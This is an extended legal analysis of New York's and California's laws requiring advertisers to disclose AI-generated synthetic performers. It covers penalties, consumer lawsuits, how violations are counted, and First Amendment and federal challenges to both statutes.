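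Marketing Brew's *New York now requires disclosure of AI performers in ads* suggested in June that some marketers might wait to see what others did. Tamon George, who runs the agency Creative Theory, told Marketing Brew that some might first want to know how much space a disclosure would need on each platform. The president of the state broadcasters' association told Huamani that local stations were ready to comply, but that is little evidence of how advertisers will label their ads.

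RollWorks offers its customers five wordings, ranging from "Ad Contains Synthetic Performer" to a joke, "No Humans Used (or harmed) in this Ad. AI Generated". The first would probably satisfy both laws. The joke would be false on any advertisement that also has a real actor, and viewers might not take it seriously. Nobody seems to have published a count of labeled advertisements or a survey of their wording, so it is unclear how many advertisers follow such advice.

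### Whether people notice and understand AI labels

Research on AI labels gives some support to plain wording. *More Human or More AI?* reports that people consistently associate terms such as "AI-generated" with AI involvement. According to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on images, earlier participants also understood "AI Generated" correctly but took "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. Neither result shows that people understand "synthetic performer", the term both statutes use. An advertiser who adds "generated with AI" therefore has better evidence that people will understand the added explanation than that they will understand the required phrase.

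Labels can attract attention in a laboratory. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment that recorded people's brain activity and eye movements while they looked at human and AI-generated faces. A label in the bottom-right corner produced a larger early brain response than no label, whether it identified the face as human or AI-generated. When a label was wrong, the response matched the label more closely than the face's true source. The researchers found no evidence that participants could reliably tell the faces apart without help, which supports the case for labeling. Labels may attract less attention in advertisements, however, because people waiting for an advertisement to end pay less attention than participants in an experiment.

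Experiments with advertisements may not measure whether people notice the label. *Value-dependent and empathy-mediated* randomly assigned participants to advertisements with or without the line "This ad was developed using AI", then excluded anyone who failed a check on whether they remembered the disclosure. This makes sense for studying how a label affects people who noticed it, but it cannot show how many viewers would miss the label on a streaming service, which is closer to the question a court would ask.

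Advertisers also have a commercial reason to make labels as inconspicuous as the law allows. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarizes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after learning that that person had used AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. *When AI admits its flaws* argues that an "AI-generated" label changes how consumers interpret the rest of an advertisement.

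Labels may also affect how people judge unlabeled content. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a study in which labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI-generated images but made participants more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made ones. Participants also became more skeptical of true claims with labeled images. The study did not test advertisements, but a similar effect could matter in California, which requires a label on the first test advertisement but not on the fifth. Viewers used to seeing labels might mistake the unlabeled animated woman for a real person.

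## Penalties and who can sue

An advertiser that leaves out a required label owes a fixed penalty in New York, while in California a court sets the amount, up to a maximum. The states differ more in who can sue. New York's statute doesn't specify who enforces it, and a buyer probably can't sue there just because the label is missing. In California, state and local prosecutors can sue, and so can a buyer who spent money because the advertisement misled them.

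### New York's fixed sums

Under section 396-b, as published by the New York State Senate, an advertiser that breaks the disclosure rule owes the state $1,000 the first time and $5,000 each time after that. These amounts are fixed, so a judge can't adjust them for the size of the advertiser or for whether it omitted the label entirely or made it slightly too small. The disclosure rule has no criminal penalty. Croke Fairchild points out that the misdemeanor still in the section applies to the 1965 rule on dealers.

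The statute does not define a "subsequent" violation. Suppose the face-cream company runs ten unlabeled advertisements one after another, and nobody complains until all ten have run. Read literally, the statute sets a penalty of $1,000 for the first and $5,000 for each of the other nine, even though the company never had a warning. The company could argue that the higher penalty is for businesses that offend again after the authorities have caught them, so all ten would count as first violations. The literal reading fits the wording better, because there is no reference to an earlier judgment or warning. It works less well if all ten advertisements appeared at the same time, since none came after another.

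### The Attorney General's role

Section 396-b has no clause giving the Attorney General power to enforce it. Another article of the General Business Law, also published by the New York State Senate, has one that lets the Attorney General seek $500 for each violation and treats repeated violations as persistent illegality. Croke Fairchild still expects the Attorney General to enforce section 396-b, using a general power in section 63(12) of the Executive Law. McDermott thinks enforcement would likely fall to the Attorney General "or another state enforcement authority".

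Section 63(12) (New York State Senate, *General duties*, 2025) applies to any business that engages in "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" or persistent illegality. On only five days' notice, the Attorney General can ask a court to stop the conduct and order restitution and damages. The office can also issue subpoenas, so it could demand the prompts and invoices that show how an agency made a synthetic spokeswoman.

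At a law firm's webinar in early 2024, Jane Azia, who led the Attorney General's consumer protection bureau, said the office understands this power to cover repeated or persistent violations of any federal, state or local law (Kelley Drye, *What We Learned from … New York*, 2024). Kelley Drye compares the procedure to summary judgment, in which a court decides a case on the evidence without a full trial.

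A single unlabeled video with thousands of viewers may count as "repeated" conduct, because the definition includes conduct that "affects more than one person".

Collecting the penalty is a more technical problem because section 63(12) mentions restitution and damages but not civil penalties. The Attorney General would therefore have to ask for the sums set in section 396-b, and the company could object that neither statute authorizes the Attorney General to collect them. A court would probably reject that objection, since accepting it would mean that nobody could collect the penalty. Other parts of section 63 also support the state's position, directing the Attorney General to prosecute all actions in which the state is interested and to pay the treasury any money received for "penalties forfeited to the people of the state".

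An injunction against further unlabeled advertising would be straightforward. Restitution would be harder, because buyers received the face cream they paid for. The state would have to show what they lost by not knowing that the spokeswoman was artificial.

Many cases may never reach a judge, because the Attorney General can accept an "assurance of discontinuance", a promise to stop, instead of suing. The business may also agree to pay the costs of the investigation. Azia said the office usually hopes for a settlement while preparing for litigation. She also said it particularly targets practices that affect vulnerable communities, especially people in economic hardship. By that standard, a missing label on an otherwise truthful face-cream advertisement would not be an obvious priority, although she was speaking two years before the disclosure rule existed.

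If an advertisement deceives people, the Attorney General can also use section 349 of the General Business Law, the state's general ban on deceptive business practices. Kelley Drye puts the maximum penalty at $5,000 per violation. The FAIR Business Practices Act, which Hochul signed in December 2025, extended section 349 to "unfair" and "abusive" practices.

A missing label doesn't fit either of the new categories, unfair or abusive, very well. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349*, an unfair practice must cause or be likely to cause "substantial injury". An abusive practice must interfere with a person's understanding of a product's terms or take unreasonable advantage of certain weaknesses, such as ignorance of the product's material risks. A viewer who mistakes an AI-generated woman in a cream ad for an actress still knows the cream's price and can read its ingredients.

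### Can a New York buyer sue?

Section 396-b gives buyers no express right to sue, so a buyer would have to rely on section 349, which lets anyone injured by a deceptive practice recover actual damages or $50, whichever is greater. If the business acted willfully or knowingly, the court can raise the award to three times the actual damages, up to $1,000. The court can also order a losing business to pay the buyer's legal fees. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, decided in January 2025 that buyers cannot add punitive damages to these sums, according to the New York Appellate Digest's *Consumer Law*.

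The same court has considered whether breaking another consumer statute is automatically deceptive under section 349. Two customers of the Fortunoff department store had bought five-year protection plans for their furniture. The plans let the provider, Valspar, cancel and refund the purchase price if the store closed, and Fortunoff went bankrupt. The customers argued that this clause broke section 395-a of the General Business Law, which forbids a provider to end a maintenance agreement early, and that selling a plan with an illegal clause was deceptive.

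Writing for the court in *Schlessinger v Valspar Corp*, Judge Read (2013) rejected the second argument. She wrote that a business does not deceive people under section 349 merely by breaking another law and keeping quiet about it, because otherwise the section would cover nearly all misconduct by businesses that deal with consumers. One judge dissented on whether the illegal clause was void but agreed that the customers could not present a breach of section 395-a as a section 349 claim.

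A buyer of the face cream would therefore lose if the complaint showed only that the advertisement lacked a label required by section 396-b. The buyer could try to distinguish *Schlessinger* by arguing that section 395-a assigned enforcement to public officials, while section 396-b does not say who enforces it. That difference might support an argument that the legislature implicitly allowed private suits under section 396-b. It would help little with a claim under section 349, because Read dismissed the section 349 claim in *Schlessinger* on the ground that the section covers only deception.

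Two features of the statutes also weaken the buyer's case. First, section 396-b provides that it does not "limit, reduce, or enlarge" anyone's rights under other laws. If a missing label automatically gave buyers a claim under section 349, it would enlarge their rights. Second, when New York's legislature wants a breach of one statute to count under section 349, it can say so expressly, as it did in the article with the $500 penalty.

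*Schlessinger* leaves a buyer another way to sue. Read distinguished three earlier cases in which a lower appeals court had allowed claims over gift cards with restrictions in small type. The small type violated a separate statute, but it could mislead customers even if that statute didn't exist. The buyer of the cream could likewise claim that the unlabeled spokeswoman deceived viewers, and mention section 396-b only as background.

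This claim is strongest if the spokeswoman says that the cream cleared her own skin. A viewer who believes her is misled about what the cream does, and would have had a good claim before June 2026. The claim is weaker if she only holds up the jar and recommends it. Television advertisers have long hired actors to do that, and a company could reasonably ask why an artificial presenter misleads people about the cream when a hired one doesn't.

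The buyer must also show an injury. In *Small v. Lorillard Tobacco Co.* (1999), New York's Court of Appeals refused to treat deception as an injury in itself. The smokers in that case said they would not have bought cigarettes if the manufacturers had been honest about nicotine, but they did not allege that the deception had affected the price. A buyer who says only "I would not have bought the cream if I had known" has the same problem. A claim that the company charged more because viewers believed in the spokeswoman would have a better chance, if the buyer could prove it.

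The FAIR Business Practices Act did not change the position of private plaintiffs. The original bill proposed statutory damages of $1,000 on top of actual damages, but the final act dropped them, according to Inside Class Actions' *New York Passes the Fair Business Practices Act* (2025). Hochul also got the legislature to agree to further amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026. These reserve claims over unfair and abusive practices for the Attorney General, according to Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices Act* (2026). Private plaintiffs can still sue only over deception, as they could in 2013.

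### Penalties and public lawyers in California

In the text on GovBuddy, section 17610 relies on the remedies of the False Advertising Law and the Unfair Competition Law. Each law has its own civil penalty, and section 17500 also has a criminal penalty.

| Section | What it allows | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 17500 | Up to six months in jail, a fine of up to $2,500, or both | Criminal prosecutors |
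| 17536 | Civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation | The Attorney General and any district attorney, county counsel or city attorney |
| 17206 | Civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation | The Attorney General, district attorneys, and some county and city lawyers |
| 17203 | Court orders to stop the practice and return money | The same public lawyers, and people who lost money or property |

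The Senate Appropriations Committee restated the criminal penalties in its May analysis of SB 1050. Jail seems unlikely for a missing label, and the civil penalties will probably matter far more.

The two civil penalties look similar, but more city attorneys can seek one than the other. Under Counsel Stack's *California § 17206*, city attorneys can generally seek the Unfair Competition Law's penalty only in cities of more than 750,000 people or in a combined city and county such as San Francisco. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17536* has no such limit. It applies to a violation of "any provision of this chapter", which includes section 17610. A small town's city attorney could therefore seek a penalty from the face-cream company under section 17536, though perhaps not under section 17206.

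Local government lawyers also have a financial reason to bring these cases. When a district attorney wins penalties under section 17536, the whole amount goes to the county treasury. When a city attorney wins them, the county and city split the money equally. In either case, public lawyers can spend the money only on enforcing consumer protection laws.

The court must impose some penalty for each violation, but section 17536 sets no minimum. The judge considers how serious and persistent the misconduct was, how long it lasted, whether the defendant acted willfully, and what the defendant can afford. These factors would let a judge treat an honest mistake about the cheering crowd in the fourth test advertisement differently from a decision to hide the spokeswoman in the first. New York's penalties are fixed sums, so a judge can't adjust them in this way, although some honest mistakes aren't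 violations there at all because the law requires knowledge.

A public lawyer who qualifies under both statutes can ask for both penalties. Section 17205 (as published by Justia) makes the Unfair Competition Law's penalties cumulative with those under other state laws, unless a statute expressly says otherwise. In the complaint in *People v. Hyundai*, the California Attorney General sought penalties under both sections 17206 and 17536 and called them "mandatory". In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties under both laws against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

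Two further penalties could apply. An advertiser that intentionally violates an injunction under the False Advertising Law owes up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 17535.5*. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17206.2* allows up to $2,500 more per violation for unfair competition "perpetrated against" service members or veterans. That phrase suggests that a prosecutor must show more than that service members or veterans saw the ad, as some veterans almost certainly would in a statewide campaign.

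### Can a California buyer sue?

Until 2004, anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public, even without having bought anything. Some lawyers used this to extract settlements from businesses over technical violations. Voters then approved Proposition 64, which limited private suits to people who have suffered an injury and, in the words of Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17204*, have "lost money or property" because of the unfair competition. The False Advertising Law has the same limit.

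The leading case on these words is *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 2011. Kwikset sold locksets marked "Made in U.S.A." although some contained Taiwanese screws or pins and others had been partly assembled in Mexico. The buyers had no complaint about how the locks worked, so a lower court held that they had lost nothing because they had paid for locks and received them. The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Werdegar explained that a buyer who relies on a false label pays more for the product than it is worth to that buyer. The extra money is an economic loss, however small, even if another person would consider the locks just as good.

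Suppose a woman in Fresno watches the first test advertisement, buys a $40 jar of the cream, and later learns that the spokeswoman was AI-generated. Under *Kwikset*, she has lost money if she can truthfully say she relied on the spokeswoman being real and would not have bought the cream otherwise. She doesn't need to show that the cream failed to work, or that the spokeswoman was her only reason for buying it, or even the decisive one.

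The company could reasonably answer that Kwikset's label described the locks, while the missing label in this case would describe someone in an advertisement, and the cream is the same either way. Werdegar's examples of kosher meat, conflict-free diamonds and union-made goods give the buyer some support, because people care about those facts even though they don't affect how a product performs. But each of those facts still concerns the product or how someone made it, and a preference for human actors in advertisements is further removed from the product. The buyer would have a stronger argument if she said that she had taken the spokeswoman's clear skin as evidence of what the cream could do.

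Werdegar treated a statute against false "Made in America" labels as evidence that lawmakers thought the country of origin mattered to buyers. The buyer can use SB 1050 in the same way, because it opens with a finding that consumers have a "substantial interest" in knowing about synthetic performers.

The cream buyer must also link the missing label to her purchase. Unlike the lock buyers, who had read false words on a package, she would be complaining about an omission, so she would have to persuade the court that she would have noticed a label and acted on it. Her claim fails if she recognized the spokeswoman as AI-generated or bought the cream before seeing the advertisement. A viewer who was annoyed but bought nothing cannot sue.

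Competitors might be able to sue. Werdegar remarks that a counterfeit Rolex harms the company that lost the sale as well as the buyer. By the same reasoning, a rival that paid for human actors and lost customers to an unlabeled advertisement has at least the basis for a claim. It would have to prove that the missing label cost it sales, which would be difficult.

An actor who lost the job to the AI-generated spokeswoman has a weaker case. The agency was free to use the spokeswoman as long as it labeled her, so the actor would have lost the work even if the company had obeyed the law. The unions and performers who supported SB 1050 will therefore mostly depend on prosecutors and customers to enforce it.

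A buyer who sues under the Unfair Competition Law can win an injunction and the return of money the business obtained unfairly, but not damages, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. In the Kwikset case, the trial judge ordered the company to stop using the label but refused to order refunds. The judge thought refunds would be expensive to administer and the labels "were not so deceptive or false" as to justify them. The woman in Fresno might recover all of her $40, part of it, or nothing.

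She has little reason to sue alone for that. She could try to represent other buyers, but Casemine's *Ca. Bus. and Prof. Code § 17203* requires anyone who does so to have lost money themselves and to comply with the state's rule on representative suits. If 50,000 people each bought a $40 jar because of the advertisement, their claims would total up to $2 million. The company would argue that most buyers never saw the advertisement or didn't care who was in it.

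Under *Kwikset*, "I would not have bought it" can be enough to show a loss in California, but under *Small* it is not enough in New York. New York awards more, though, because a buyer who does prove deception and injury there receives at least $50, which is more than the price of the jar.

### Ten unlabeled advertisements

Neither disclosure law defines what counts as one violation. It could be each advertisement, each placement or each day, as Croke Fairchild observes about New York. Suppose the face-cream company, which has no earlier violations, knowingly runs ten different unlabeled advertisements in a total of 200 placements, and both states require labels on all ten.

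| One violation for each... | New York, fixed sum | California, maximum under one law | California, maximum under both laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement (10) | $46,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Placement (200) | $996,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |

New York's figures are based on a literal reading of "subsequent", under which the company would owe $1,000 for the first violation and $5,000 for each of the other nine or 199. If the higher rate applied only after an earlier finding against the company, it would owe $10,000 or $200,000 instead. California's figures are maximums, and a judge who thought the violations trivial could order a small fraction of them.

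New York's law is probably better read as counting violations by advertisement. The duty applies to someone who "produces or creates" an advertisement, and the disclosure must be in it, so a company that makes one video without a label has committed one violation, however often a station shows it. The state could argue from the words "in any medium or media in which such advertisement appears" that each new placement is a new violation, but those words seem to describe which advertisements the rule covers. A court might also hesitate to multiply a penalty it cannot reduce.

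Even with this count, it is unclear whether different versions of an advertisement count separately. If an agency cuts a 30-second video to 15 seconds and then to 6, the state could count three advertisements, two of which would carry a $5,000 penalty each.

Placement matters more in California than in New York, because section 17610 forbids a person to create an unlabeled advertisement *and* cause its publication. Because publication is part of the violation, a prosecutor has a good textual argument for counting every placement as a separate violation.

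California courts may also count violations by the number of people involved. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the state Supreme Court counted one violation for each customer who heard misrepresentations, regardless of how many false statements were made. An appeal court adapted this approach to newspaper advertising in *People v. Superior Court (Olson)* (1979). It counted at least one violation for each publication, plus one for each reader who bought the product or asked about it in response.

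Under the *Olson* approach, the maximum penalties in the table are too low. If 4,000 people bought the cream in response to the 200 placements, there would be 4,200 violations, and the maximum under one statute would be $10.5 million. A judge would be unlikely to order anything close to that for missing labels, given the factors in section 17536. But the higher maximum would give a prosecutor a reason to count buyers in settlement talks.

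California's AI Transparency Act sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation and counts each day as a separate violation. SB 1050 has no comparable provision, which leaves open how its violations would be counted. Under a daily count, the penalty would not depend on the number of ad placements, and an advertiser could limit it by correcting a mistake quickly.

### The request for time to correct mistakes

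In the August floor alert, which the Computer and Communications Industry Association published, a coalition of trade groups asked legislators for three changes to SB 1050. They wanted to remove private lawsuits, leave enforcement to the Attorney General alone, and give advertisers 30 days' notice to correct an advertisement before any enforcement action. They warned of lawsuits over "judgment calls" about whether a label was clear enough, and said that small advertisers and local broadcasters would suffer most. The act includes none of these changes. District attorneys and buyers can sue, and an advertiser that adds a label the day after a complaint has still broken the law.

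The alert overstates how easy it is to bring a private suit, since Proposition 64 already prevents lawyers from suing over a label that misled none of their clients. The groups' point about uncertainty was better, because defending a lawsuit costs money even when the plaintiff has no real claim, and an advertiser cannot be sure in advance whether a court will find its wording "substantially similar" to California's model phrases. The Senate Appropriations Committee also recognized that extra litigation was possible, describing the potential pressure on court budgets as "unknown, significant to major".

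A 30-day cure period would have let a company with a short campaign run an unlabeled advertisement until someone complained, keep it running for most of the notice period, and then stop without penalty. A shorter period, or one available only for a first violation, would have addressed much of the industry's complaint while weakening the rule less.

New York has no cure period for advertisers. Under section 63(12), the Attorney General gives a business five days' notice before going to court, but correcting the advertisement in that time doesn't cancel the violation. If the Attorney General uses section 349, the business normally has ten calendar days to explain in writing why the state should not sue. The amendments Hochul signed in March lengthened this period from five business days. A company could use the time to add a label and ask for leniency, but the Attorney General would not have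 to agree.

### Enforcement so far

No penalty or lawsuit under New York's disclosure rule had become public by early December 2026, six months after the rule took effect. As of August 31, Croke Fairchild knew of no major litigation directly challenging section 396-b, and its alert mentions no enforcement action. Investigations and informal settlements may not be made public, so the lack of known cases does not prove that every advertiser has complied or that the Attorney General has ignored the law. California's prosecutors and buyers cannot bring cases under section 17610 until January 1, 2027.

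## Free speech and federal challenges to the two laws

The First Amendment limits a state's power to make people speak, so an advertiser could ask a court to strike down either law. Both laws would probably survive in a case like the first test advertisement, where viewers may mistake an AI-generated spokeswoman for a real woman whose skin shows the cream's effects. They are harder to defend where the label tells buyers little about the product, as with the cheering crowd in the fourth advertisement. The laws could also face federal challenges under an executive order that President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, the same day Governor Hochul signed New York's law. The order directs federal officials to challenge state AI laws, but it cannot repeal them.

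### When a state may require an advertiser to state a fact

Courts protect advertising less than political speech or art, and they are stricter about bans than about required disclosures. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), a state that restricts truthful advertising must show that the restriction directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary, a test known as intermediate scrutiny.

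The easier test for disclosures comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state discipline him for the omission. It reasoned that the Constitution protects advertising mainly because of the information it gives consumers, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in leaving a fact out. A required disclosure passes if it meets three conditions:

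1. It consists of "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what the advertiser offers.
2. It is "reasonably related" to the state's interest in preventing deception.
3. It is not "unjustified or unduly burdensome".

The Supreme Court limited this leniency in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, even those opposed to abortion, to tell women that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply the *Zauderer* test because the notice concerned services the clinics didn't provide and because abortion is a controversial topic.

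Unlicensed centers had to disclose that they had no license, and the Court held that this notice would probably fail even under *Zauderer*. California had not shown that women misunderstood what the centers were, so the harm was "purely hypothetical". The notice could also drown out a center's own message, since a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to include a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages.

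### The October 2025 ruling on algorithmic prices

The closest recent test of a required technology label also comes from New York. The state's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires businesses that use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set that customer's price to display, in capitals, "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued before the law took effect. It said customers would wrongly assume that stores were exploiting sensitive information or raising prices.

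Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal district court in Manhattan dismissed the case on October 8, 2025. In his opinion, reprinted in the National Retail Federation's *Brief and Special Appendix for Plaintiff-Appellant* (2026), he applied *Zauderer*. He found the sentence factual because the law requires it only when it is true, and he called the predictions about customers' reactions speculative. He wrote that the fact that a particular store uses algorithmic pricing is not controversial, even though people may argue about the practice. Retailers also remain free to tell customers that the practice lowers prices.

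The federation objected that the label did not correct a misleading statement. Rakoff replied that the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, also applies *Zauderer* to labels that simply inform buyers, such as Vermont's labels on products containing mercury. He added that the state did not need to supply data to justify the rule, and that one sentence in any legible font was not an undue burden, even on a crowded web page.

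Much of this reasoning also applies to the performer laws. Each requires a label only when an advertisement contains a synthetic performer, so the label will usually be true. Whether a performer is AI-generated is a question of fact, even though people disagree strongly about whether AI should replace actors. California's model phrases, at six and five words, are also shorter than the eleven-word pricing label.

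Advertisers might bring better evidence than the retailers did, because experiments have found that people trust someone less after learning that the person used AI. But those results show only that a true label can reduce trust, not that it misleads people.

The comparison is weakest on the connection between the label and the product. In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), the Second Circuit ruled against a Vermont law on labeling milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone. It held that "consumer curiosity" could not justify a label about a production method with no discernible effect on the milk. Rakoff easily distinguished that case because a price is part of what a store offers. A face cream, however, is the same whether the performer in its ad is real or synthetic.

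New York has two reasonable answers. First, viewers may treat a spokeswoman's skin as evidence of what a face cream does, so whether she is artificial bears on the product. This argument works well for face cream but badly for car insurance. Second, in *Volokh v. James* (2025), the Second Circuit approved of disclosures that help people make "more informed choices" about where to spend their screen time. If that interest is enough for a social network's users, it may be enough for people deciding whether to trust an advertisement. This argument would cover both products, but it stretches a decision about the terms of using a service.

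### The appeal and two later cases

The federation appealed on October 31, 2025. It argues that Rakoff should not have decided the case before either side had produced evidence, and that he should have applied intermediate scrutiny. The state answered in February with the New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026). The Second Circuit does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

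In June the legislature passed a bill that would ban prices based on personal data and change the disclosure required for other algorithmic pricing, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). Hochul had until December 31 to act on it. If the bill replaces the current disclosure rule, the judges might never decide whether the original disclosure sentence was constitutional.

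In August the same appeals court, the Second Circuit, ruled against a different kind of required disclosure in *DoorDash, Inc. v. City of New York* (2026). A city law made delivery apps give restaurants their customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and orders. The court found that the law compelled the apps to disclose information about their customers and not just about their own services, according to Reuters' *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps’ data unconstitutional* (2026). Gibson Dunn (2026), which represented DoorDash, reported that the court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny instead of *Zauderer*.

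A performer label is closer to the pricing label than to a customer list, because it describes the advertiser's own advertisement. But an advertiser could argue that *Zauderer* doesn't apply because an advertisement isn't itself the product or service being sold. If that argument succeeded, the state would have to explain why it hadn't chosen a narrower rule. Judge Richard Wesley faulted New York City for ignoring "substantially less burdensome alternatives", such as asking customers to opt in. The Reason Foundation's proposal to label only testimonials and professional endorsements would be an obvious alternative to either performer law.

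A state also cannot avoid the First Amendment by pointing out that software made the advertisement. In *RealPage v. James*, decided on September 29, 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni held that rent recommendations generated by software are commercial speech (Devlin, 2026, *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*). She temporarily blocked a New York law that stopped landlords from setting rents based on certain recommendations, though she called the decision a "close call". Her ruling has little bearing on whether the labels are valid, because it concerned a restriction rather than a disclosure requirement.

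### How California's law would fare

California's legislature wrote part of SB 1050 with these tests in mind. In the text on GovBuddy, the legislature declares that consumers have a "substantial interest" in knowing about synthetic performers, and that disclosure is "necessary to prevent deceptive or misleading advertising practices". It also says it intends a "purely factual commercial disclosure", a phrase that follows *Zauderer* closely but leaves out "uncontroversial".

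The bill's findings give the state's lawyers an official purpose to defend, but a court decides for itself whether a disclosure is factual. The findings were also in the bill when Senator Ashby introduced it, before any committee had heard a witness, so they are closer to the sponsor's premises than to conclusions drawn from evidence.

In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee added that the state "likely" had a substantial interest, because a synthetic performer can look flawless in a way that is impossible in real life and may be "inherently deceptive". It also suggested that some consumers may want to consider whether a company hires human actors. The argument about flawlessness is strong for cosmetics. The argument about hiring resembles the consumer curiosity that the court found insufficient in the Vermont milk case, although that decision doesn't bind courts in California. The committee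 discussed *Central Hudson* and *Zauderer* but not *NIFLA*, a case California had lost over a disclosure law eight years earlier.

The law is easier to defend now that it requires a label only for performers who are prominent and give a "realistic" impression of a human performance. It also defines the standard for disclosure, which gives advertisers more guidance than an adjective alone would. Advertisers can still use synthetic performers and add their own explanation, which supports the claim that the burden is light.

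The model wording has a benefit, but its phrase "synthetic performer" might mislead viewers. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, blocked a required warning that the weedkiller glyphosate was "known" to cause cancer. The state gave "known" a technical meaning that ordinary consumers would not understand, so a literally true warning could mislead them. Similarly, a viewer could reasonably take "synthetic performer" to mean that no human performed at all, even if an actor voiced the AI-generated face. This objection is weaker because the advertiser may add that a human supplied the voice.

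The question of burden is hardest for podcast ads, where the spoken model phrase takes up about a fifth of a 15-second spot. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit blocked a San Francisco rule requiring health warnings to fill 20 percent of certain advertisements for sugary drinks, because the city had not shown that the warnings needed to be that large. In a 2024 case that Rakoff cites, the Fifth Circuit accepted tobacco warnings that took up the same share of an advertisement. California can point out that section 17610 sets no minimum length, but the model phrase is only six words, so advertisers can't shorten it much.

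Enforcement also makes California's law more burdensome than the New York pricing-label law Rakoff upheld. Only New York's Attorney General can enforce the pricing label, and only after sending a letter that gives the business time to correct the violation. In California, prosecutors and private plaintiffs can take an advertiser to court without such a warning. Rakoff did not rely on New York's milder procedure when he discussed the burden, but a challenger would mention the difference.

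### How New York's law would fare

The text of New York's 2025 performer law published by the State Senate contains no findings, which is a weakness, but a court could take the law's purpose from the sponsor's justification. Judge Rakoff did something similar with the pricing act, which also had little legislative history. He took its purpose from a budget memorandum and a sponsor's memorandum on a similar bill.

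The law's failure to define "conspicuously" is a greater problem. An advertiser faces a fixed penalty without knowing how large or long a label must be, and might argue that the law is too vague to enforce. Courts apply words like "conspicuous" in many consumer laws, so the argument would probably fail for an advertiser who used no label. It would be stronger for one whose label a judge later found slightly too small.

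New York's law is easier to defend because it doesn't prescribe the disclosure's wording. If "synthetic performer" would confuse viewers, the advertiser can describe the figure in other words, so it can't easily argue that the state is forcing it to mislead them. The actual-knowledge requirement also helps, because the state never demands a statement that the advertiser doesn't know to be true. The law also exempts audio advertisements, where labels would take up the most airtime.

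The main weakness of New York's law is its breadth. It applies no matter how prominent the performer is, so it may require a label for a computer-generated extra whom few viewers notice. Its definition might also include a stadium crowd that an agency made by copying footage of real people. Calling those people synthetic would be misleading and perhaps false, and a court could refuse to apply the law to them or read the definition more narrowly.

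The breadth of New York's law does protect it from one objection. A challenger could argue that California's law undermines its own purpose by leaving out the animated woman in the fifth test advertisement, although *Zauderer* allows a state to address only part of a problem.

### The objection that the advertisements deceive no one

In August TechNet and its allies told legislators that SB 1050 puts labels on "advertisements that deceive no one". Their alert did not mention the First Amendment, but the same complaint could easily be made as a constitutional argument. If everything in an advertisement is true and a silent AI-generated model only illustrates a cream, the label prevents no deception. Opponents had made a related point in April, that the bill lacked advertising law's usual test of whether a statement is material, meaning likely to influence what people buy.

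Supporters answer that even if the script is true, viewers falsely believe they are watching a human being. There is evidence that people often can't recognize synthetic performers on their own, so this harm is less hypothetical than the one in *NIFLA*. Disclosure also lets people who care about actors' jobs act on that preference.

Both sides can cite *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.* (1965). A television commercial appeared to show shaving cream softening sandpaper, but the advertiser had used a sheet of plexiglass covered with sand. The Supreme Court held that the undisclosed prop was deceptive because the advertiser presented it as proof. The Court saw no such problem with using mashed potatoes in place of ice cream in a scene that was not presented as proof of a claim about the product.

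An AI-generated woman whose clear skin seems to demonstrate the cream is like the false sandpaper. The crowd in the fourth advertisement is closer to the mashed potatoes. A law limited to performers who serve as proof would therefore be safer than either statute. *Zauderer* doesn't require the safest law, though, and a judge who follows Rakoff would probably accept informing viewers as a sufficient purpose. The objection is most likely to succeed in a challenge to particular uses, such as background extras, where the state would find it hardest to explain what the label adds.

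### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump's order gave the US Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue over state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy of minimal regulation. According to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Curbing Onerous State AI Laws*, the task force may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* reported that the order also gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws and to set conditions on states' broadband funding.

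Sidley's *Unpacking the December 11, 2025 Executive Order* notes that the order singles out laws compelling disclosures that may infringe the First Amendment. But the wording quoted by Morrison Foerster (2025) covers information required "in a manner that would violate the First Amendment", so the order adds nothing to the constitutional argument. Officials would still have to show that a performer label fails the courts' tests.

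The president cannot repeal a state statute. ZwillGen (2025) explains that state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them. Federal agencies can sometimes override state law with regulations, but only within the powers Congress has given them. An advertiser therefore can't cite the order to justify omitting a label. The funding conditions might still pressure a state without any court ruling.

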